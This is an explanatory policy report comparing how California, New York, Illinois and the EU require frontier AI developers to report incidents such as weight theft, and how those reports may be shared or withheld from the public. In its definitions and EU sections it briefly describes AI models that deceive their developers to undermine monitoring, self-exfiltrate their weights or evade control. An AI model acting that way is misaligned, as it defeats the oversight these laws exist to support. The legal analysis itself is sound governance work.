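# Confidentiality and onward sharing of frontier AI security incident reports

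## What is a weight-breach report, and when does a law require one?

A weight-breach report is a notice in which an AI developer tells a public authority that someone has gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, altered them or copied them out. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, to report certain incidents, which can include weight breaches. These reports go to a government office, not to the public, so their value depends on what that office shares. It also depends on which breaches lawmakers require developers to report and how much detail a report must include.

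### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. When a user types a question, the software converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and converts the result back into words. The weights make up the whole model apart from a fairly small amount of surrounding code.

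Model weights are also just a file, and even a very large model's weights can fit on a single hard drive. The documentation form in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, has a top size bracket of more than one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, one trillion parameters take up about two terabytes.

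Most customers use a model without ever having its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the model. A thief with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without those servers, and so outside those controls. The stolen model would still have its training to decline dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training.

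After an ordinary breach, the victim can often undo part of the damage, for instance by resetting a stolen password. An AI company can't undo the theft of model weights this way, because new passwords don't affect a copy that has already been taken. If a domestic rival has the copy, a court can order the rival to delete it and send someone to check. A foreign government can ignore the order, and even if it agreed to delete the file, it could keep a duplicate that nobody outside would find. A report can't recover the weights, but it can warn other developers who may face the same intruder, give defenders time to prepare for what the stolen model can do, and let investigators trace how the intruder got in while the logs still exist. The copy loses value relative to newer models, but it remains dangerous if it can already help with a weapon.

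### Critical safety incidents in the three states

The state laws all use one term, the critical safety incident. California enacted it first, in SB 53. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the legislature overhauled in amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, uses the same definition.

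The reporting duty binds frontier developers: those who train, or start to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model built on broad data) with more than 10^26 computing operations. For them, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
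- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model that undermines its own developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model, including its storage, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

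The first item covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, which excludes most thefts. Suppose that intruders working for a foreign government spend a month inside a developer's network and copy the complete weights of an unreleased model, and the developer later confirms the loss. On a plain reading, none of the three states requires a report under the first item, because nobody has died or been injured. If the thieves later use the model in a way that kills someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, but the developer would have to learn of the death and connect it with the stolen copy. It would have very little evidence to work with if the thieves ran the model on their own hardware.

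The other items don't cover the theft either. The thief is a person and the model has done nothing, so there is no loss of control and no deception. The second item doesn't apply because the loss has to come from an incident in which the model itself does one of the three listed things, and here a spy copied a file. This is true even though the statutes in California and Illinois count intangible property as property and the weights of a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion. (Illinois also excludes a fall in the value of the company's equity.) Even a later cyberattack with the stolen model could go uncovered if human operators direct it closely, because it would not count as conduct without meaningful human oversight.

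A model that deceived its developer to copy out its own weights could trigger a report even if nobody was hurt, because the fourth item requires only materially increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service took the same weights and nobody was hurt, that would not trigger a report.

The emergency rule requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not cover the silent theft of a frontier model either. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports, but only of critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, which also excludes such a theft. A developer can still choose to send a below-threshold report, meaning one that no law requires.

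There is a case for some condition of this kind, because "unauthorized access" alone would include an employee who opened the wrong storage folder, and an office that received hundreds of such reports might miss the one that mattered. Injury is a strange condition to choose, though. The California Legislature justified the reporting duty by the need to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a stolen frontier model in hostile hands is a clear emerging risk. The drafters used a milder test for the deception item but did not apply it to weights. They clearly considered theft elsewhere, since SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, whether or not anyone is injured.

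### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models, to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (text reproduced in *Article 55* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list the copying of model weights, but an authority could argue that stealing such a valuable file is serious harm to property, even though the provider still has the original.

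The Code of Practice's reporting timetable has a category for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", and it does not require that anyone be harmed. The European Commission's glossary to the Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" out of secure storage, whether by an unauthorized actor or by the model itself. On that wording, the silent theft described above appears reportable under the Code, but it is not reportable under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

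The category may not cover the theft of model weights. It applies where "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach, which fits a model that escapes or attacks better than one that a thief copies from storage. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reprinted by ai-act-law.eu, supports this narrower reading because it refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Under the Code's glossary, the definitions in Article 3 of the Act also prevail over any competing reading of the Code, and Article 3(49) has no category for cybersecurity.

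On the stronger reading, a company that has signed the Code should still report a theft by outsiders. If only escape by the model counted, the definition would not need to mention an "unauthorised actor". But the Code is voluntary, and a provider that has not signed may show compliance in other ways. It can argue from Article 3(49) alone that nothing reportable has happened. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) does not settle the point, because it covers the separate duty for high-risk AI systems under Article 73, not Article 55(1)(c).

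A provider that failed to prevent a weight breach might also have broken Article 55(1)(d), which requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but does not require a report. The Code has a weaker reporting requirement for failed thefts, which it covers as near misses, meaning situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories include data on near misses in their incident reports when the near misses form part of a connected pattern. A near miss that materially undermines the company's case that its risks are acceptable is also a ground for updating the risk report it files on each model.

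### What the developer must write

California and Illinois both require the receiving office to set up a reporting mechanism that covers the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. But Illinois includes only the first three in the developer's own duty to disclose, so a developer could meet that duty as written without mentioning internal use.

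The European form is longer. The Commission published its template on 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow the Code's commitment on incident reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note on the template by the law firm act legal, lists nine pieces of information. The table compares them with the four state items.

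| Subject | California and Illinois | Commission template |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or best approximations |
| Grounds and harm | Reasons the incident qualifies | Resulting harm and the victims |
| Events | Short and plain statement | Chain of events that led to the incident |
| Internal use | Whether the incident was associated with it | No separate item |
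| Model | No separate item | The model involved |
| Evidence | No separate item | Available material on the model's involvement |
| Response | No separate item | What the provider has done or plans to do |
| Advice | No separate item | What the provider recommends that authorities do |
| Cause | No separate item | Root cause analysis, including the model's outputs |
| Patterns | No separate item | Connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses |

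An investigator learns from the state form that a breach happened, roughly when, and why the developer thinks the law applies. For a weight breach, the reason is that someone has been hurt. The answer on internal use is also useful, because a yes suggests that the breach may involve a model the public has never seen, whose abilities outsiders have had no chance to test.

The form has no item for much of what an investigator would want to know first, including how the intruder got in, which accounts or machines the intruder used, whether the copy is complete, whether the intruder still has access, and whom the developer suspects. A developer may put all of this in the plain statement, since the statutes set a minimum and no maximum, and it may amend the report later, but it doesn't have to do either. California's section on incident reports, which the policy archive AGORA reprints in full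 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the receiving office to review what developers send but gives it no express power to demand logs or other evidence. In New York, according to DWT, the financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act "as needed", and it could presumably use that power to ask for more.

The European template would be more useful to an investigator, mainly because it covers the chain of events and the evidence. Signatories must also update unresolved cases and file a final report, while in the states any follow-up is optional. But the template suits model misbehavior better than theft. Its root cause analysis centers on the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them, and a thief who copies the weights from storage may never have run the model. It also has no field for naming a suspect. The act legal note reports the Commission's warning that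 information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and short-lived, and may be gone by the time a provider notices the incident. This includes access logs, so a provider that has not saved them beforehand will have little to put in the longer European form either.

A first report has to be somewhat brief because developers rarely know the full story in the first days. A short report also puts fewer security details into a government file that someone might steal.

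### When the duties begin

California's governor approved the state's law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York amendments and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois postpones its duties on published safety frameworks and outside audits until 2028. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and that providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

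Once an event qualifies, California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that the event occurred, and the EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. All three states require notice within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

A report that meets these conditions goes to an emergency-management office in California, a financial regulator in New York, an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois, or the AI Office in Brussels. None of these is an intelligence service, so any reported weight breach raises the questions of who holds the report, who may read it, and who can act on it.

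## Which authorities receive the reports, and whom may they tell?

All three state laws allow the office that receives a report to share it with other authorities, but none requires it to. The permitted recipients differ from law to law.

### The receiving offices

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, reprinted by the legal research site Counsel Stack, sets out its duties. Developers file through an online portal linked from Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a cyber unit that works with several partner agencies, so staff who understand network intrusions are likely to see a report of a model-weight breach early.

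It is less clear how Cal OES will sort its reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. (Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, now works at Cal OES.) Triage matters because the portal also takes reports from the public, as well as large developers' periodic summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but only "may" review those from the public, so an outside researcher's tip about a theft could lawfully go unread.

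California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, sees the developer's report only if Cal OES passes it on. The Attorney General can also send reports to other authorities. That power probably matters most for whistleblower reports, which AI company employees can send directly to the Attorney General.

Illinois avoids this dependence by having developers file with two offices at once. One is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency, and the other is the Attorney General, who alone can sue for civil penalties under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. Both offices will have the report within 72 hours, and neither has to wait for the other to share it. Developers may be more guarded, though, because any admission goes directly to the office that could sue over it.

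In New York, reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, which usually supervises banks and insurers. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, does not name the office and says only that it is within the department and answers to the superintendent. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* identifies it as DIGIT.

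DIGIT is very new. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, who joined department staff already working on the law, according to local radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, from the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, puts the state's budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, which must cover both staff and computer systems, and reports that the state had not decided how many people DIGIT would employ.

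In the EU, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act directs providers to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, so it already deals with the companies that would be reporting. Article 3(48) defines national competent authorities as market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law, and notifying authorities, which approve the organizations that certify products. The term does not cover cyber agencies or intelligence services as such, though a member state may choose to give one of these jobs to its cyber agency. Article 55 does not explain when a report to national authorities is appropriate, so the provider has to judge.

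### New York's change of recipient

New York's law originally named different recipients. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, required large developers to disclose each safety incident to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours, the same deadline as now. The amendments repealed that text, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists them as chapter 96 of the state's laws.

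Hochul's published reasons don't explain the new recipient. In her memorandum on the original bill, quoted by DWT, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", which is a reason to tighten definitions rather than to change who receives reports. She also wanted to align the act with California's law, but California's reports go to an emergency agency, and New York's homeland security division would have been the closer match.

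There is still a good case for the Department of Financial Services. DWT says it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its cybersecurity rules already require financial companies to give notice of certain incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience taking short early reports and following up for details. It can also write binding rules, which Cal OES has no general power to do under SB 53. Under section 1429 of the amended act, DIGIT may consider extra reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma after "information" makes the phrase ambiguous, but on either reading DIGIT could require developers to supply more after a breach than the short statement in the first report, and perhaps to agree in advance on how that information will be shared.

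The amended act also requires large frontier developers to register and name three contacts who will answer inquiries from DIGIT "or other governmental entities". If DIGIT forwards a report to the state police, a detective can call the company directly instead of sending questions back through a financial regulator. Illinois has the same requirement, but California's reporting section has nothing similar. New York also charges large developers the cost of running the scheme, so DIGIT should depend less on the state's annual budget than an office funded from general taxes would.

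A financial regulator may also have better connections to its counterparts in other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential frontier AI reports between states. New York would then not have to build its own secure system. But the platform would solve only the technical problem. Each state that joined would still need legal authority to send its reports, which California and Illinois may lack.

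Under the original act, the state's homeland security division would have received every report directly within 72 hours. Now it receives a report only if DIGIT decides to send one. WRFA lists the division among the agencies helping to implement the act, so its staff and DIGIT's should know each other, but that role gives the division no right to see reports.

The Attorney General also lost direct access to the reports, though less completely, because DIGIT must consider sending them to that office "as appropriate". The Attorney General still enforces the act and, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), announced a dedicated AI unit to do so on 17 November 2026. The unit will depend on DIGIT for the reports it needs to judge whether a company reported late or left something out. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell,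 from $10 million to $1 million, and only large frontier developers can incur it, although smaller frontier developers must also report.

The most serious loss is that developers have to report fewer kinds of incidents. The original definition covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes that a model commits on its own. If a foreign government copied a model that could help build a biological weapon, the developer would very probably have had to report it. Under the amended act, the developer has to report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result.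 I think this matters much more than the change of office, because even a well-connected office may never learn of an incident that developers don't have to report.

### The power to pass a report on

The table lists whom each office may tell and what the office must consider first. For the EU, it covers only Article 78 of the AI Act, the Act's general confidentiality rule.

| | California | Illinois | New York | European Union |
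|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may pass a report on | Cal OES or the Attorney General | The emergency agency or the Attorney General | DIGIT | The Commission and member states |
| Permitted recipients | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate State agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Authorities with existing rights to exchange information; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
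| Trade-secret and security risks | Must "strongly consider" them | Must "strongly consider" them | "May consider" them | Must protect these interests |
| Other documents covered | Whistleblower reports | None | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Any information obtained under the Act |
| Duty to forward | None | None | None, but must consider telling the Attorney General | None in Article 78 |
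| Deadline for forwarding | None | None | None | None in Article 78 |

New York's power to share reports is the widest, because the amended act does not define "governmental entities". The term could cover a city police force, another state's emergency agency, the FBI or a regulator abroad. It might also cover the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The center is based at Binghamton University, a state university, so DIGIT could plausibly treat it as governmental and ask it to assess what a stolen model can do.

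DIGIT can also forward large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. This could be valuable after the theft of an unreleased model, because the summary may be the only document the government has that describes what the model can do. California and Illinois collect similar summaries, but their sharing clauses don't mention them.

California and Illinois instead list the permitted recipients, and neither list includes other states, local police or foreign governments. "State agencies" in a California statute would normally mean California's own, and the Illinois act capitalizes "State", which is how it refers to Illinois. A court might treat the lists as complete, reasoning that lawmakers who name some recipients mean to exclude the rest. But neither act forbids the office to tell anyone else, and an emergency agency could argue that its general powers to cooperate with other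 states allow it to share the report. A cautious government lawyer would probably advise sending the report to the federal government, which is on both lists, and asking federal officials to tell the other state.

How much this gap matters depends on where the model is. Suppose intruders copy the weights of a model sold nationwide and use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Once all three laws are in force, the developer must report to DIGIT and both Illinois offices within 72 hours of reasonably believing this has happened, and to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Each state gets its own report, so none needs another to share. DIGIT might have its report twelve days before Cal OES does, and could send California a copy in the meantime.

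If the company had never released the model and had built and used it only in California, it would not have to report the theft to DIGIT, because New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. New York would learn of the theft only if another government told it, and Cal OES has no express power to do so. This gap matters because unreleased models are often a company's most capable.

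None of the three laws gives the receiving office an express power to send a report to another AI company, although the same intruder may well target a competitor next. The office could still warn others about the intruder's methods without sending the report. Cal OES already sponsors free membership for California's public bodies in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network that circulates cyber threat warnings among state and local governments. A warning sent through the network would reach many public bodies quickly, but AI companies are not members.

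### How much the tests constrain the offices

An official at Cal OES can satisfy the duty to "strongly consider" a developer's trade secrets by thinking hard about them, and can then send the full report to the Governor. Neither California nor Illinois requires the office to consult the developer first, record its reasons or remove sensitive details. New York's wording is only "may consider", so an official there could forward a report without thinking about trade secrets at all.

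The laws differ more in what the official must consider. New York's act gives examples of factors to weigh when deciding whether to share a report, including the severity of the incident, ongoing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. Most of these are reasons to share. California and Illinois list only risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This list applies "when transmitting reports", which suggests that it refers to the dangers of sending one, though the public safety and national security items could also be read as reasons to share, since silence about a stolen model is dangerous too.

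A cautious official in California or Illinois has a reason to wait before forwarding a report. If a forwarded report leaks, critics can ask whether the office strongly considered the risks, but the office breaks no rule in the act by keeping a report, even if another agency then misses its chance to respond.

After Cal OES reviews a report, its next duty under the section is to include the incident in an annual summary without names. It could therefore also keep a report received in February until the following year and still comply with the section. The 24-hour emergency notice requirement binds only developers, so it doesn't require Cal OES to forward anything.

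There are reasonable arguments for letting the office decide whether to tell the federal government about a report. A duty to forward every report would put sensitive security details into more hands, even when an incident turns out to be minor, and investigators sometimes need an office to keep quiet while they watch an intruder. But a law could allow for both problems by requiring the office to decide within a few days whether to tell the federal government, and to write down its reasons if it chose not to. None of the three states requires this.

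California may revisit its law. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. They include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). These proposals do not change Cal OES's current powers.

All three sharing clauses cover "reports of critical safety incidents", and a theft that has hurt nobody usually falls below that threshold. If a developer voluntarily reports such a theft, the clauses neither expressly authorize the receiving office to share the report nor expressly require it to weigh the risks of doing so. The office could probably still share the report under its general powers, but the developer would have little idea beforehand who might see it, which is a reason not to volunteer it. The simplest solution is for the developer to send copies to every authority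 it wants to inform, which none of these laws prohibits.

### Exchange within and beyond the European Union

EU law treats incident reports as confidential by default but allows some exchange. Article 55(3) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything providers submit under Article 55, including incident reports. Article 78(1) requires everyone who applies the Act, including the Commission and the market surveillance authorities, to protect trade secrets, public and national security, and several other interests.

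Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission and member states to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. They also do not affect any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. If a provider reported a theft to the AI Office and a national authority had a legal right to the details, the AI Office could not refuse simply because the report contained trade secrets.

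But Article 78(4) only preserves existing rights. A national cyber agency that wanted the report would need a right to it under some other law, or would have to ask the AI Office to share it voluntarily. Like the American state laws, Article 78 sets no deadline for telling anyone.

Article 78(3) also requires consultation before disclosing some of the information that authorities exchange in confidence. This duty applies when the information concerns high-risk AI systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities and disclosure would endanger public or national security. It would rarely apply to a stolen general-purpose model, but it could if the model also powered a police system and a national authority had supplied details of how the police used it.

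The rule for countries outside the EU is stricter. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in those countries only if they have already concluded a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements.

Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so thefts will often take place in a third country. If a Californian company reports a theft that injured nobody to the AI Office under the Code of Practice, the AI Office may be the only public authority that knows, because no state law requires a report. To pass the confidential details to the United States under paragraph 5, it would need an arrangement already in place and a recipient that counts as a regulatory authority. New York's Department of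 Financial Services clearly regulates companies. An emergency-management office is less clearly a regulatory authority, and a criminal investigation agency such as the FBI even less so, though police cooperation agreements might provide another way to share the details.

New York's act has no matching condition. If DIGIT received the first report, it could send a copy to the AI Office, as another governmental entity, without any prior arrangement. The AI Office would need an arrangement in place before it could reply with its own confidential details.

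### Federal substitutes

All three state laws let the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules, so developers may eventually report to the federal government instead. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as complying for as long as it meets that standard. If it falls short, it violates the state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that opted in, if a state had designated it.

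California and New York set nearly identical conditions for the federal standard. It must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's own incident reporting rules, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Because each state compares the standard with its own rules, it might qualify in only one of them. For example, a federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but would be hard to call equivalent to New York's 72 hours.

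Illinois goes further in two ways. California and New York "may" designate a substitute, while Illinois's emergency agency "shall" designate one or more that meet its conditions. A developer that follows the Illinois substitute also counts as complying with the entire act, including its rules on published safety frameworks and outside audits, which explains why Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

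The states differ most on whether they still receive incident reports when a developer uses a federal substitute. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT copies at the same time as it sends the reports to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, and the federal standard does not need to provide for reports to California. Illinois's section on substitutes has the same omission. A developer could therefore report a deadly breach of its model weights to a federal agency without telling Cal OES, which would have to learn of it from that agency or from the news.

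For a theft by a foreign government, reporting directly to the federal government could be an improvement, since federal agencies have powers against foreign states that California lacks. But Cal OES would lose its chance to warn the Governor or protect state systems. California can also penalize a large developer that ignores the federal standard, but it would struggle to detect violations without copies of the reports. New York's rule fixes both problems and only requires the developer to send one more email.

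No state appears to have designated a federal substitute. New York's and Illinois's provisions are not yet in force. California's are, but Cal OES's reporting page directs developers to its own portal and mentions no federal alternative. A general federal rule on reporting cyberattacks would probably not qualify, because it would not be written to cover a model that deceives its own developer.

The Trump administration has pushed to go further, and DWT describes a national policy framework that calls for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on AI development. A federal substitute for state reporting takes effect only when a state designates it, and New York still receives copies of the reports. If Congress overrode the state reporting duties entirely, New York would lose those copies unless the new federal law provided for them.

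## Can the public obtain a report?

A journalist who suspects that someone has stolen a frontier model can ask the government for the developer's incident report, but the government will probably refuse. California, New York and Illinois exempt these reports from their public-records laws, and the EU's exceptions are broad enough to cover most of them. Each state exemption protects only a particular kind of document, though, so it may not cover the emails officials write about a report, the copies they send to other offices, or voluntary reports that don't match the statute's description.

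### How a records request works

A public-records law gives people a right to see documents that the government holds. The requester describes the documents in writing and normally doesn't have to explain why they want them. The agency searches its files and must release what it finds unless an exemption applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency usually has to black out that part and release the rest. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the agency has to justify it.

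California agencies currently have 10 days to decide whether to release a record. From 1 January 2027 they will have 10 business days, according to *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), a note by the law firm Sheppard. (The same reforms bar AI systems from making requests themselves, though people may still use them to help.) Agencies in New York and Illinois have five business days to respond, the European Commission has 15 working days, and US federal agencies have 20. All of them can take longer in some circumstances. Requesters in New York have 30 days to appeal a denial, which the think tank Empire Center (2014) proposed raising to 90.

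### What each law exempts

In California, section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code exempts critical safety incident reports submitted to Cal OES under that section from public disclosure requirements. It also exempts whistleblower reports by developers' employees and developers' assessments of the risks from internal use. The exemption covers the entire report and has no end date, so Cal OES doesn't have to release a redacted version, even years later.

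California's constitution requires lawmakers to explain any new limit on public access. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature said that publishing these documents might endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". It did not mention trade secrets or harm to a company's reputation, which could matter in a close case because the constitution also requires courts to read limits on access narrowly. An account of how an intruder got in clearly fits the stated purpose, but an email showing that a developer reported late does not.

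Section 1422(6) of New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports from disclosure under Article 6 of the Public Officers Law, the state's records law. It also exempts internal-use risk assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. The drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the reference. A court would probably read the exemption as the drafters intended, but a requester could argue that it does not cover the summaries.

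The Illinois General Assembly exempted from public disclosure "any report of a critical safety incident" submitted to the emergency agency or the Attorney General. It left out California's phrase "pursuant to this section", so the exemption more clearly covers voluntary reports and tips from the public, as long as they describe a critical safety incident.

The EU has no exemption specific to AI incidents. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents held by the Commission, including those a provider sent to its AI Office. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. That override does not apply to public security, so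 the Commission could still refuse a request on that ground even if the requester proved that the public badly needed to know about a theft.

The investigations exception would matter most if the AI Office began examining whether the provider had protected its model adequately. In merger and state-aid cases, the EU's courts have let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential without checking each document. The Commission may ask for the same treatment here and cite the AI Act's confidentiality rules in support.

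| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records law | Public Records Act | Article 6, Public Officers Law | Freedom of Information Act | Regulation 1049/2001 |
| Incident reports covered | Those submitted to Cal OES under section 22757.13 | Those submitted to DIGIT under section 1422 | Any submitted to the emergency agency or Attorney General | Any whose release would harm a protected interest |
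| Effect | Permits refusal, though another law may forbid release by Cal OES | Permits refusal | Permits refusal, on the better reading | Requires refusal |
| Copies sent to other public bodies | Not mentioned | Expressly exempt | Not mentioned | National law governs copies held by national authorities |
| End date | None | None | None | Usually 30 years at most |

### Whether officials may release a report anyway

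California's courts generally treat exemptions in the Public Records Act as permission to withhold a record, not as a ban on releasing it. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a state appeals court let people sue to stop an agency from releasing records about them, but only where some other law makes the records confidential. Under that approach, Cal OES could publish a developer's report unless the developer had a separate legal ground, such as trade-secret law, to prevent it. The news site CalMatters writes that the contents of these reports "cannot be provided to the public via records requests", which goes further than subdivision (f) does by itself.

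However, another California law, the California Legislature's *CA AB979*, may supply the missing ban on release. It concerns the state's cyber center, and Cal OES (2025) lists its effective date as 1 January 2026, the same as SB 53's. A September 2025 analysis for the California Legislature describes the bill as prohibiting the release of Cal OES records that are exempt "under express provisions" of the Public Records Act.

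A requester could answer that the exemption for incident reports is in the Business and Professions Code, not the Public Records Act. The developer has a good reply, because the Public Records Act itself exempts records that other state laws exempt. The prohibition, as the analysis describes it, also covers records for which the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Cal OES's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it that it must not release a report. But the prohibition applies to Cal OES's records and may not bind the Governor or the Attorney General if they hold copies.

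Under section 87 of New York's Public Officers Law, as reprinted in a State Senate bill, an agency "may deny access" to records that a statute specifically exempts. The state's highest court has read that wording as leaving the decision to the agency, so DIGIT could choose to release a report.

The more natural reading of the Illinois Freedom of Information Act is that the public can't demand an AI incident report but officials may choose to release it. The Act's list of exemptions begins with "shall be exempt from inspection and copying", which could be read as a ban on release. But the item for AI incident reports refers only to information "exempt from disclosure", while several other items refer to information "prohibited from being disclosed" under other statutes, so lawmakers had wording available in the same list if they wanted to forbid release.

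Under the Public Records Act, a California agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives its exemption, so if Cal OES gave a report to one reporter, it would struggle to refuse others. An accidental release doesn't waive the exemption, as the California Supreme Court held in *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016). Officially sharing a report with another government body doesn't waive it either, because officials doing their jobs are not "members of the public" under the Act. A developer that announces its own breach doesn't waive Cal OES's exemption, because waiver depends on what the agency does, but the announcement makes secrecy harder to justify.

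### Emails, notes and briefings

Suppose Cal OES receives a report of a deadly breach of model weights. An analyst writes a briefing for the director, who emails the Governor's staff, and someone takes notes on a call with the developer. The developer submitted none of these documents, so on a plain reading the exemption for a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" doesn't cover them. A court would probably let Cal OES black out passages that repeat the report, since the exemption would otherwise be useless. To withhold the rest of the briefing, such as the director's decision to wait a month before telling federal officials, Cal OES would need another exemption.

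Illinois has the same gap, though its drafters clearly knew how to avoid it. The act exempts "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" that outside auditors of developers prepare, if the state comes to hold them, but it has no matching language for documents that officials prepare about an incident.

Cal OES can also invoke other exemptions. The most useful one covers investigations and intelligence information, and it expressly applies to Cal OES as well as police agencies. Another protects preliminary drafts and notes in some circumstances, and a third lets an agency withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

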